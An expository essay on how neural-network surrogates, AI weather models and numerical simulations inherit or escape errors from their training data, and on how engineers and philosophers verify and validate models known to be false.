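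A network also doesn't have to copy every error in its solver. In a test by Koehler and Thuerey, a solver for the Burgers equation stopped its repeated calculation too early in each step, so its shocks moved at the wrong speed. They trained a network on only the first two snapshots of each run, when the flow was still smooth and this error was small. For a number of steps, the network moved shocks more accurately than the solver did. By contrast, the false diffusion in the experiments of Mohan and colleagues was present throughout the training run. A user can't tell which of these situations applies from a close match between a network and its solver, and needs a better solution to compare them with.

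### Small errors that add up

Errors in a learned force, like those of the two Euler methods, can add up or cancel, even when their average size is the same. For example, a bead slides without friction round a circular wire of radius 1, pushed by a learned force that is wrong by 0.001 everywhere. If the error always points in the direction of motion, it adds 0.001 × 2π, or about 0.0063, units of energy per lap, and about 6.3 units after 1,000 laps. If the error always points east, it speeds the bead up on one half of the circle and slows it down equally on the other, so it adds no energy over a full lap.

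A force is *conservative* if it does no net work round any closed path. Forces derived from an energy are always conservative, but deriving them typically makes each prediction two to three times slower, so some researchers train networks to predict the forces directly.

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, trained both kinds of network on the same quantum-mechanical calculations for liquid water. The direct network's force errors were about 30% larger. On a scale from 0, for conservative forces, to 1, for forces with no conservative part, it scored only 0.004, and ORB, a general-purpose direct model, scored 0.015. Yet in a simulation of isolated water, their direct network heated the water by about 7 degrees every trillionth of a second. ORB, which had not been trained on this water data, heated it ten times faster. With forces derived from an energy, the temperature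 fluctuated around its starting value.

Many simulations include a *thermostat*, a rule that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. Bigi and colleagues found that a thermostat could correct the average temperature but leave or cause other problems. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the temperature right but slowed the molecules' movement about fivefold, so the simulation had to run for longer, which cancelled the time saved by using direct forces. A thermostat acting on all the atoms together disturbed the motion less and kept the average temperature right, but the oxygen atoms were 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold. With ORB, the oxygen was 70 degrees too cold.

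They solved this by training one network to predict both kinds of force. The simulation used the direct forces at most steps and corrected them with energy-derived forces at every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, which uses the slower energy-derived forces throughout. The run took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) reported another way to speed up simulations while conserving energy.

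Some uses may not need conservative forces. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a model with separate networks for energy and forces, which did better than a leading conservative model at finding stable arrangements of atoms. Such a search removes energy, so a small false energy gain does less harm than in a long simulation of motion. But if the forces are not conservative, the search can loop instead of settling. In Bigi and colleagues' tests, accurate networks that predicted forces directly reached reasonable arrangements, though sometimes without a clear point at which to stop, while an inaccurate one failed badly.

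### What built-in physics leaves open

A network that derives its forces from an energy conserves that energy, even if that energy is wrong. A learned spring that is 10% too stiff can conserve its energy perfectly while oscillating about 5% too fast, and after ten swings it will be half a swing ahead of the real spring. The simulation still needs a suitable numerical method and time step, as *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) points out.

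Tests of consistency have the same limitation. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) compares two models of a pair of atoms that predict identical, slightly wrong forces. Model A's energy is also wrong, but it is the energy from which those forces derive. Model B's energy is exactly right, so it doesn't match the forces. On a test of whether forces and energy agree, A scores a perfect 1.00 and B scores 0.43, although B is more accurate and both would produce the same motion because their forces are the same. The test detects a mismatch between forces and energy, but it cannot show which is wrong, or whether a model that passes is right.

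Symmetries work similarly. A network with built-in rotational symmetry gives a molecule the same energy in every orientation, so it doesn't need training examples of each one. Any error in the energy is also the same in every orientation. Researchers can also teach this symmetry by adding rotated copies of the examples to the training data, and can check it by rotating an input and comparing the predictions. Energy conservation is harder to teach or check because it depends on how the force on each atom changes as every other atom moves. This is a good reason to build in energy conservation for long simulations, even where a network can learn rotational symmetry from examples.

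### Bounding the error of one prediction

For some equations, a user can bound a network's error without knowing the true solution. The user needs the residual and a *stability constant*, which limits how much error a given residual can cause. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give the example of −u″ = a on an interval of length L, with fixed values at the ends. If the residual is nowhere larger than ε and the end values are wrong by at most δ, the error is at most

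(L²/8)ε + δ.

For the equation u″ = f on an interval of length 1, if a network matches the end values exactly and its residual is at most 0.01 everywhere, its error is at most 0.00125. The error bound is the residual multiplied by a constant, here 1/8. For an equation close to resonance, that constant can be so large that a small residual guarantees almost nothing about the error.

The bound on the residual must hold everywhere, as *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) also requires, so checking grid points is not enough. Hsiang and colleagues describe a change to an input that is zero at all eight points of a grid but raises a simple operator's output by 0.1 everywhere. Their method avoids such gaps by carrying upper and lower limits for the whole domain through each layer of the network. They applied it to a weather network with 572.5 million parameters, but there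 the limits bound the highest temperature the network predicts in a region, not its error relative to the actual weather.

Dovelos's method needs only a network's output. Any guessed pattern of voltages with the right values at the electrodes implies at least as much heat as the true pattern. If 1 volt is applied across two 1-ohm resistors in series, guessing 0.6 volts at the midpoint instead of 0.5 implies 0.52 watts of heat instead of 0.5, and so a resistance of 1.92 ohms instead of 2. A guessed voltage pattern therefore gives a lower limit on the resistance, and a guessed current that conserves charge gives an upper one. For the catheter, a separate program computes both limits from the predicted fields and allows for rounding.

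Dovelos first tested networks that predict how to combine a few patterns taken from solver runs. Inside the training range, the two limits were at most 0.0021% apart. Outside it, where the conformal intervals had failed, the limits were 0.3% to 25% apart and still enclosed the right answer. A Fourier neural operator at first gave limits too far apart to be useful, because extremely thin grid cells turned its small errors in voltage into large errors in energy. After Dovelos changed the mesh and training, the limits were 0.57% to 0.84% apart inside the training range.

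If the limits are too far apart, the user knows not to rely on the prediction, but must still run a solver or retrain the network to get a better one. Dovelos tested only one linear, time-independent problem. In a chaotic flow, the stability constant grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, so a guaranteed bound on the exact state soon becomes too wide to use.

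## Why do AI weather models that miss known physics forecast so well?

Nobody can put a useful limit on the error of a single weather forecast a week ahead, but forecasters can check their earlier forecasts every day. On most measures, neural networks now beat the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting centre. Yet the networks don't reproduce the very fast growth of tiny disturbances, a well-established feature of the atmosphere, and this may be part of the reason they forecast well.

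### Training on reconstructed weather

Networks have no complete record of past weather to learn from, because weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere only at scattered places and times. ECMWF fills the gaps by combining the observations with a short forecast from its physics model, and meteorologists call the resulting estimate of the whole atmosphere an *analysis*. A *reanalysis* applies the same procedure to past decades. Learned weather models mostly depend on ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, and on its daily analyses for training and for their starting states, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

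ERA5 comes from a physics model with cells about 31 kilometres wide. Typical weather networks, like those for the rod's wake, predict one step at a time, with each step covering 6 to 24 hours. ECMWF trained the current ensemble version of its network, AIFS, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, then adjusted it further using analyses for 2018 to 2024.

Unlike most surrogates, such a network can become more accurate than the physics model that produces its examples, because observations keep correcting that model. But it still depends on the model. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that if physics models deteriorated, so would the training data, the starting states and the benchmarks. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in 2026, it had to adapt AIFS to the new analyses. The ensemble version lost some skill, most of all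 in the Arctic, according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*.

ECMWF began running a single-forecast version of AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025. It added an *ensemble* version, which produces a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty, on 1 July. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that AIFS's errors up to about two weeks ahead are typically 5% to 15% smaller than the physics model's. AIFS can also forecast rain half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but makes the storms too weak. AIFS uses 31-kilometre cells, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics model, which ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes as still indispensable for fine detail. The 2026 upgrade added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF found the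 single-forecast version better than the physics model on both.

The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced its own learned models in December 2025. Its learned ensemble stays skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than its physics-based one, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). NOAA also runs a hybrid that combines 31 forecasts from each ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the hybrid outperforms both ensembles. This suggests the two kinds of model make partly different errors.

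ECMWF is also testing AI-DOP, a network that trains on observations alone and needs no analyses (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). To start a forecast, it steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows, and it can produce the forecast within minutes of new data arriving. By November 2026, ECMWF was running two prototypes every day, with cells about 100 and 30 kilometres wide, though they used only some of the available observations. Beucler and colleagues note that even systems of this kind still rely on physics models, because some of the observational products they use involve physical modelling.

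### The butterfly effect in the strict sense

People often use "butterfly effect" for any chaotic growth of small differences, as in the Lorenz system. If errors simply doubled every day, each halving of the error in the starting state would add a day to the forecast range, so forecasters could extend it without limit.

In the strict sense, the butterfly effect means that errors in smaller weather patterns grow faster, so confining the initial error to smaller patterns extends the forecast by less each time. Suppose errors take 6 days to spread through the largest patterns, 3 days through patterns a size smaller, 1.5 days through the next size, and so on. Confining the initial error to ever smaller sizes then extends the forecast from 6 days to 9, 10.5 and 11.25, but never to 12. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that even the largest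 patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather, one of the first networks to rival ECMWF's physics model, lacked this effect. Differences in its starting state as large as today's measurement uncertainty grew much as they do in a physics model, but tiny differences grew no faster. This result would wrongly imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

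Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test on six learned models and compared them with ICON, a German physics model. They started each ensemble from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In ICON with 2.5-kilometre cells, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. The energy of large differences doubles in about a day, which is growth of about 40% in 12 hours. In runs with coarser cells, ICON's forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days, however small the initial differences were.

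Pangu-Weather and a much larger network, Aurora, showed no fast growth and no such limit. Some others did show fast growth, but not where it was raining. In two of them, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the growth came from numerical noise on the graphics chip and disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on an ordinary processor.

More recent *probabilistic* networks use random numbers to generate a range of possible forecasts. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days in June 2021 and examined the winds' energy at each scale. The Earth's rotation and the layering of the air make large-scale flow almost two-dimensional. Energy in such a flow passes mainly from smaller eddies to larger ones, the opposite direction to ordinary turbulence.

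Over four and a half days, the small scales in the physics ensemble lost energy and the largest scales gained it. The probabilistic version of NeuralGCM, which uses a solver for large-scale flow and a network for the rest, showed a similar shift but had too little energy at scales below about 600 kilometres. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy but did not shift it between scales correctly. GenCast and the AIFS ensemble gained energy at small scales, while FourCastNet 3's energy changed little overall there. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, which describes another test of GenCast, also reports a noise-like error at medium scales.

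These results show that a realistic amount of small-scale energy doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. However, Chen and colleagues inferred the transfer from changes in energy at each scale, and friction can also cause those changes. The learned models also did not start from the same states as the physics ensemble. The evidence about the butterfly effect is weaker. At a scale of 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM's spread began more than ten times too small and remained too small. The other three models began with about as much spread as that scale can hold, so their spread could not grow.

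### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts have a single cause. They trained one network on 40 years of ERA5 data, with a grid spacing of about 100 kilometres, to predict the atmosphere 24 hours later. They then trained an identical network to predict it 24 hours earlier, which they call *backcasting*, and ran each network repeatedly on its own output.

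The score for each forecast and backcast was the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average in the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up. By the usual standard, a prediction is useful while this correlation stays above 0.6. The forecasts were useful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5.

The backcasts should have failed almost at once. Friction and mixing smooth out differences, so a solver that runs the equations backwards magnifies them, with the smallest-scale differences growing fastest. A ripple of heat with half the wavelength of another fades four times as fast, and grows four times as fast in reverse. Even in the three-variable Lorenz system, tiny errors grow about 16 times faster backwards than forwards.

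A network can avoid this because it learns which states usually precede the present one, rather than running an equation backwards. Suppose that a town's temperature is 10 degrees above normal, and that such departures shrink on average to 60% of their size in a day, while random weather keeps creating new ones. The best guess for tomorrow is 6 degrees above normal. If the random process has the same statistics in both directions of time, the best guess for yesterday is also 6 degrees above normal. Reversing the rule "shrink to 60%" would instead give 16.7 degrees above normal for yesterday and about 1,650 degrees above normal for ten days ago.

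Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the training data are closer to reversible than the atmosphere is, because they lack the small, fast motions that dissipate energy most strongly. Some irreversibility remains, which would explain why the past is still harder to predict than the future. In ERA5, the gap between forecasts and backcasts was widest in the tropics, where rain and mixing make the air's behaviour most irreversible. Networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified climate model, could also backcast. PlaSim's output is not corrected with observations, so the corrections in ERA5 cannot explain why backcasting works.

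### What happens when a network sees everything?

The atmosphere is too complex for anyone to supply a network with every scale of its motion, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the *Lorenz 96* system. Its 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns, and its 256 fast ones stand for small-scale processes. One step of the solver corresponds to 36 minutes if we match the system's error growth to the atmosphere's. The researchers trained 12 networks of the same design, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received only the slow variables and others received all 264. Each network's time step was 1, 5 or 10 solver steps.

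Networks given only the slow variables every 10 steps behaved like the weather networks. They forecast well, could backcast, and lacked the butterfly effect. When networks were given all the variables at every step, they behaved much more like the equations. Their backcasts blew up, and tiny errors grew very fast. But after 4.5 days, their forecasts of the slow variables had errors about seven times as large as those of the first group.

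These figures for the forecasting networks come from the measured growth rates and errors, with time converted to the atmosphere's scale:

| Variables seen | Length of step | Error after one step | Time for a tiny error to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 6 hours | 0.048 | 30 hours |
| Slow only | 36 minutes | 0.0056 | 27 hours |
| All | 36 minutes | 0.038 | 3 hours |
| Solver with the true equations | 36 minutes | – | 4 hours |

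This supports their explanation that *coarse-graining* makes the learned system more predictable than the real one. Coarse-graining here means removing small scales, fast changes or some variables from the training data. Thunderstorms, for example, carry heat and moisture upwards, and their average effect depends largely on conditions included in a network's input. The network can learn that effect from examples without simulating individual storms. A physics model with fine cells simulates each storm, and an error in one soon spreads to its surroundings. A physics model with coarse cells has to use a simplified formula for the average effect, and such formulas are a leading source of its errors. Like artificial viscosity, the learned average represents the effect of small-scale processes that the model does not resolve.

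Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer this mainly to explain why 40 years of data are enough, not as a full explanation of why networks beat physics models, which also depends on how good those formulas are. An earlier estimate held that forecasting by finding a close match in past weather would take about 10³⁰ years of records. They acknowledge that neural networks also learn more efficiently than such matching, for example by applying what happened in one region to another.

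Fast growth doesn't fully explain the seven-fold loss of accuracy, because the table shows that the network with all the variables was already about seven times less accurate after one 36-minute step, before fast growth had much time to act. In principle, this network could have matched the other by ignoring the fast variables. But training minimised its average error over all 264 variables, and the 8 slow ones counted for only 3% of the total. Some of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from the training objective. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tried several network sizes and many training settings, and found the same overall pattern.

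### Averaging and accumulated error

Selz and Craig explain the missing butterfly effect differently. Analyses are uncertain, and a network trained to minimise its average error does best by predicting roughly the average of the likely outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, forecasting a weak storm spread over both tracks gives a smaller average squared error than forecasting a sharp storm on one track, which would be wrong half the time. Two nearly identical starting states have nearly the same range of likely outcomes, so Selz and Craig expect a well-trained network to give nearly the same forecast for both.

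There is good evidence that this isn't the whole cause. The Lorenz 96 and PlaSim data contain no analysis errors, yet networks trained on coarse versions of them lack the effect. All 12 Lorenz 96 networks minimised squared error, but those whose data covered enough of the system still showed fast growth. GenCast also lacks the effect, even though it generates sharp individual outcomes instead of an average.

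The Lorenz 96 result does not rule out averaging as a cause, however. A network given every variable and trained to predict one solver step ahead has only one possible outcome, so it has nothing to average. When the fast variables are hidden, many outcomes are consistent with the network's inputs, and training on squared error makes it predict their average. In such networks, coarse data and averaging probably both contribute. The evidence from GenCast and similar networks is more useful for separating the two, and it favours coarse data as the common cause.

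Tiny differences still grow fast in PlaSim's solver, even though its cells are about 300 kilometres wide, so coarse cells alone do not remove the butterfly effect. The solver takes 20-minute steps, while the networks were trained on states 6 or 24 hours apart. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of time steps in a real weather model, using the four published Pangu-Weather networks, which have steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, tiny differences grew faster and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

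That drop could be accumulated error, because the one-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day. If each step magnified small errors by 3% too much, that excess alone would double them every day. Pangu-Weather's designers already knew that its accuracy falls with shorter steps, and meant the short-step networks only to fill in the hours between longer steps. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) also found that forecasts made by repeating small steps were very sensitive to the choice of inputs.

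Some of the evidence fits the butterfly effect better. Errors that affect two runs equally would not drive them apart. In the one-hour network, the differences between runs grew first at small scales and then spread to larger ones, as they do in the atmosphere. But that network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and its fastest growth did not always occur where it was raining. Its forecasts could become unphysical near the poles, so the main measurement of how fast the differences grew left out latitudes above 60 degrees.

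The Lorenz 96 results make the Pangu-Weather test harder to interpret. For networks given only slow variables, cutting the time step to a tenth only shortened the doubling time from 30 hours to 27. If ERA5 were equally coarse, shorter steps alone should not have produced fast growth in Pangu-Weather. The growth may have occurred because ERA5 retains enough small-scale detail to show up in hourly data, or because network errors compounded, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The coarse-graining explanation is well supported in Lorenz 96 and plausible for the atmosphere, but Pangu-Weather's fall from 9.3 days to 2.0 is weak evidence for it.

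A network that misses some physics may still follow other physical rules. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that learned weather models solve physical equations that differ from the conventional ones. A grid-based solver does something similar, because its output follows its modified equation more closely than the original equation.

### Where the missing physics matters

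The missing butterfly effect does no visible harm to ordinary forecasts. The effect would begin to dominate forecast errors only if forecasters cut the uncertainty in their starting states to about a tenth of what it is now. Selz and Craig suggest possible exceptions, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone turning into a mid-latitude storm, where small-scale errors may spread quickly and spoil forecasts for places downstream.

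The networks are much less suitable for estimating how far ahead anyone could predict the weather. Beucler and colleagues mention recent studies in which learned models stay predictable for more than two weeks once researchers optimise the starting state. But a network that lacks the process thought to limit forecasts is poor evidence that no limit exists. Selz and Craig trust physics models more on this question. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious, because much of what meteorologists know about the limit also comes from flawed simulations.

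Forecasts several weeks ahead depend heavily on an ensemble whose spread matches its likely error. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes ECMWF's new experimental neural-network forecasts, which extend up to six weeks ahead. If a network's errors grow too slowly, its ensemble could have too little spread. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raised this concern but did not test it.

Some researchers worry most about networks that imitate climate models over many years. Before training, developers often reduce the output of kilometre-scale simulations to cells about 100 kilometres wide and to intervals of hours or a day. The network then learns the average effect of storms in the climates in its training data, and that average may change as the world warms. Simple learned models with missing variables fail to reproduce how a system responds to outside changes. Next week's weather is usually close to conditions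 in the training data, but record-breaking weather and a much warmer climate are not.

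## How is a false model tested for a given use?

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, but a climate scientist predicting the rainfall of 2080 or an engineer whose aircraft has not yet flown must decide now whether to trust the model. They can still test it, and engineers divide the tests into two kinds. *Verification* checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and *validation* checks the model's output against the target system. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* describes the difference as solving the equations correctly versus solving the correct equations. A model known to be false does not have literally correct equations, so validating it means finding out whether its output is good enough for a particular job.

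### Checking the program and the grid

One way to verify a program is to give it a problem whose answer is already known. Few realistic problems have known answers, so Roache, a specialist in computational fluid dynamics, recommends the *method of manufactured solutions*. The tester picks an answer first and then works out which problem it solves. Suppose that a program solves u″ = f between x = 0 and x = 1 by replacing u″ with

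[u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)]/h².

The tester picks u = x⁴, for which f = 12x², and gives the program this f and the end values 0 and 1. With steps of 0.1, a correct program's answer at the midpoint is 0.0025 too high. With steps of 0.05, the error is a quarter of that, as it should be for a second-order method. If a programmer had accidentally multiplied the formula by 1.01, the error at the midpoint would level off at about 0.004 however fine the grid. The test checks only the program, so x⁴ doesn't have to describe anything physical.

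A correct program can still give a poor answer on a coarse grid, so users also need to verify individual calculations. Suppose that an engineer computes an engine inlet's *pressure recovery*, the share of the incoming air's pressure that the inlet preserves. On three grids, each with cells half as wide as the last, the answers are 0.9653, 0.9701 and 0.9713. The second change, 0.0012, is a quarter of the first, 0.0048, so the error is shrinking as the square of the cell width and the observed order is 2. Richardson extrapolation then puts the limit at

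0.9713 + 0.0012/(2² − 1) = 0.9717.

Engineers often report the remaining uncertainty as Roache's *grid convergence index* (GCI), which is the estimated relative error on the finest grid multiplied by a safety factor:

GCI = 1.25 × (0.0012/0.9713)/(2² − 1) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The NPARC Alliance tutorial *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* recommends a safety factor of 1.25 for comparisons of three or more grids and 3 for comparisons of two. The alliance is a US partnership that develops flow-simulation software.

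The division by 2² − 1 accounts for how much the grid changed. If the engineer had compared the finest grid with one whose cells were only 10% wider, the two answers would have differed by less than 0.01%, even though the finest grid's error is about 0.04%. The index divides that difference by 1.1² − 1, or 0.21, which gives the correct error of about 0.04%.

The NPARC Alliance also suggests a check that the grids are fine enough. For a second-order method, the index for the two coarser grids should be about four times the index for the two finer ones. But if an engineer has calculated the order from the same three answers, the check will always pass, because the algebra guarantees the expected ratio. Comparing the observed order with the scheme's theoretical order is more informative. In the tutorial's example the observed order was 1.79 instead of 2, which the Alliance attributes to uneven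 grids, shocks and the turbulence model, among other things. Phillips and Roy (2014) point out that extrapolation is accurate only once the grids are sufficiently fine, so a fourth grid would be a further check.

These tests check whether a program solves its equations correctly, not whether the equations describe the air accurately. In *Grid Convergence for Turbulent Flows* (2015), Diskin, Thomas and colleagues ran three separate programs on finer and finer grids for the flow past a wing section and a flat plate, and the answers appeared to converge to the same values. This is good evidence that all three solve their equations correctly. But they used the same simplified model of turbulence, so they would have agreed even if that model were badly wrong.

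### Comparing the model with an experiment

Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that people can verify programs with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck. Validation is difficult partly because a prediction can differ from a measurement for several reasons. An *uncertainty budget* lists these reasons and how much each is likely to contribute.

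Suppose that a wind-tunnel test of the inlet gives a pressure recovery of 0.958, with an uncertainty of 0.004. The engineer doesn't know the exact speed and angle of the incoming air, which makes the prediction uncertain by 0.003, and the grid adds 0.0005. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

√(0.004² + 0.003² + 0.0005²) ≈ 0.005.

The prediction of 0.9713 is 0.0133 above the measurement, more than two and a half times the combined uncertainty. The model itself is therefore probably wrong, by about 0.008 to 0.018. The grid accounts for only 1% of the sum under the square root, so refining it further would waste computing time. If the measurement had been 0.968, the gap of 0.0033 would have been within the uncertainty, and the engineer could have concluded only that any error in the model was too small for this experiment to detect.

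### When errors cancel

Errors of opposite sign can also partly cancel. Suppose a model's assumptions make the predicted drag on a car 3 newtons too high, while a coarse grid makes it 2 newtons too low, so the prediction is 1 newton too high. If the user refines the grid until it makes the drag only 0.5 newtons too low, the prediction becomes 2.5 newtons too high. Someone who judged only by the match with experiment would conclude that the coarse grid was better and might go back to it. At a higher speed, however, the error from the assumptions might grow to 6 newtons while the coarse grid's error stayed the same, making the prediction 4 newtons too high.

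Chemists have argued about a real case of this kind in *density functional theory*. According to *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (2018), more than 30,000 papers a year use this theory. The theory gives the energy of an atom, molecule or solid from its *electron density*, which is how its electrons are spread out in space. A theorem shows that an exact rule for this exists, called the exact *functional*, and that the true density is the one for which the rule gives the lowest energy. Nobody has the exact functional in a usable form, so researchers choose from hundreds of approximations. Developers base some of these on conditions that the exact functional must satisfy, and fit others to known energies.

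In *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) computed the electron densities of 14 atoms and ions with 128 functionals and compared them with densities from a more accurate method. Newer functionals gave better densities until the early 2000s, then worse ones, because developers had begun fitting flexible functionals to data with less regard for the physical conditions. These functionals predicted energies well. If they did so because they were closer to the exact functional, they should have predicted densities well too, so the result suggested that their energies were accurate because errors cancelled.

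Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path"*, replied that the evidence was too narrow. Thirteen of the 14 atoms and ions had only two or four electrons, and ten had charges between +3 and +8, which do not occur in ordinary chemistry. The nine functionals that departed from the trend all came from one research group. The original paper measured density errors on these atoms and ions but took its energy errors from tests on other molecules. Kepp compared the two errors on the same systems, using some of the four-electron ions. With most methods, both errors grew together as the ions' charge increased. M06-2X, a functional that had ranked very low in the original paper, did well on both energy and density.

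Kepp's reply undermines the claim about the whole field, but not the finding that some functionals had become more accurate for molecular energies while becoming less accurate for these densities. Later work is consistent with this narrower finding. Gubler, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Charge Densities in Electronic Structure Calculations*, found that modern functionals can give highly accurate densities. *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy-Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (2026) proposes constraining the density to overcome the trade-off.

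The clearest evidence of cancellation comes from *barrier heights*, the energies that molecules must gain before they can react. Chemists have known for about 30 years that some functionals predict barriers much better with densities from Hartree–Fock theory, an older method, than with their own. The usual explanation was that the Hartree–Fock densities were more accurate. To test this, researchers split the error into the part that a functional would make even with the exact density and the part that an inexact density adds. *Understanding density driven errors for reaction barrier heights* (2022) reports that Hartree–Fock densities, which were expected to shrink the second part, instead changed its sign from negative to positive, so that it offset the first.

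That study had to use stand-ins for the exact densities. *Unconventional Error Cancellation Explains the Success of Hartree-Fock Density Functional Theory* (2023) repeated the test with accurate densities for the reaction of hydrogen with fluorine and found the same strong cancellation. For this reaction, replacing the Hartree–Fock density with the exact one would make the computed barrier less accurate, just as the finer grid made the drag less accurate.

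### Can anyone verify a model of the natural world?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing it to be true, partly because errors in a model can cancel without anyone noticing. They think verification is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every part is established independently.

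A groundwater model is open, meaning that its inputs are not fully known. It needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock in every cell. The cells may be kilometres wide, but geologists usually measure much smaller pieces of rock, and only in a few places. If the model's prediction fails, the modeller may not be able to tell which assumption was wrong. If it succeeds, a different model might have succeeded too, so concluding that the model is true is a fallacy, called *affirming the consequent*. For example, if someone promises to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining.

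This argument does not rule out verification in the engineers' sense. Oreskes and her co-authors accept that the mathematical parts of a program can be verified, and they regard comparison with a known solution as essential, though they would call it benchmarking. Their criticism of *calibration*, the adjustment of a model to fit data, matters more in practice. Some hydrologists adjusted their models to half of the data and then used the other half for what they called verification. The models usually fit the second half poorly, so the hydrologists adjusted them again, which made that half part of the calibration too. Developers of neural networks make the same mistake if they keep changing a network after seeing its results on the final test runs.

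Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only to some degree, and that more numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. The philosopher Wendy Parker thinks that even confirmation is the wrong aim for most models. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she points out that it makes little sense to look for evidence that a model is true when everyone knows it is false. It can also be dangerous, because people who come to trust the model in general may rely on results that its false assumptions have distorted.

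### Adequate for what?

Parker proposes testing a different hypothesis, that the model is *adequate for a purpose*. For repeated use, this means that the user is very likely to achieve the purpose in uses of a specified kind. The specification has to cover the goal, the target system, the user, the method and the circumstances. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might want to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level at certain places on the coast within 48 hours. With their usual procedure, a model could be adequate for that purpose in today's climate but inadequate in a warmer one. It could also be inadequate because of the method, if one of the model's simplifications magnifies the errors that forecasters typically make in estimating the starting conditions.

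Climate scientists already evaluate models in this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some climate models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but kept them when estimating some other variables.

In Parker's view, cancelling errors are not always a fault. If the user of the drag model needs an answer within 2 newtons, the fine grid is inadequate, but the coarse one is adequate as long as its errors cancel reliably in all the intended uses. One good match is weak evidence of that. The direct test is to try the model on a representative sample of those uses. If the model succeeded only 95% of the time, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be less than 5%. But runs at a single speed would not be a representative sample for someone who plans to use the model at several speeds.

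### What if there are no data to test against?

People need to know whether a model of drifting radioactive material is adequate before a nuclear accident happens. Climate scientists predict what would happen under several possible paths of future emissions, at most one of which will occur. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, add that researchers can check a weather model's predictions almost every day but a climate model's only about once a decade, and that a model that works in today's climate may not work in a different one.

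The philosopher Joel Katzav therefore thinks that adequacy for purpose is the wrong standard for climate models, and that scientists should ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to test for. This saves the standard, but it doesn't help a planner who needs to know how likely a flood is to decide how high to build a dyke. Parker accepts that sometimes nobody will be able to tell whether a model is adequate for anything important.

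Modellers can still appeal to the track record of what went into a model, which for Winsberg includes the theory, the computing techniques and the modellers' own judgement. Fields (2014), in *When Simulations Conflict*, objects that two models can both have a good track record on all three and still disagree. In Fields's example, researchers used two well-built climate models to predict where the pea leafminer, an insect pest, could live in North America, and in some cases got drastically different answers.

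Fields would also require *robustness*, meaning that several simulations built in different ways give similar results. This is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence when the models are less independent. Ten networks trained on the same solver may all reproduce its truncation error, and most learned weather models depend on the same reanalysis.

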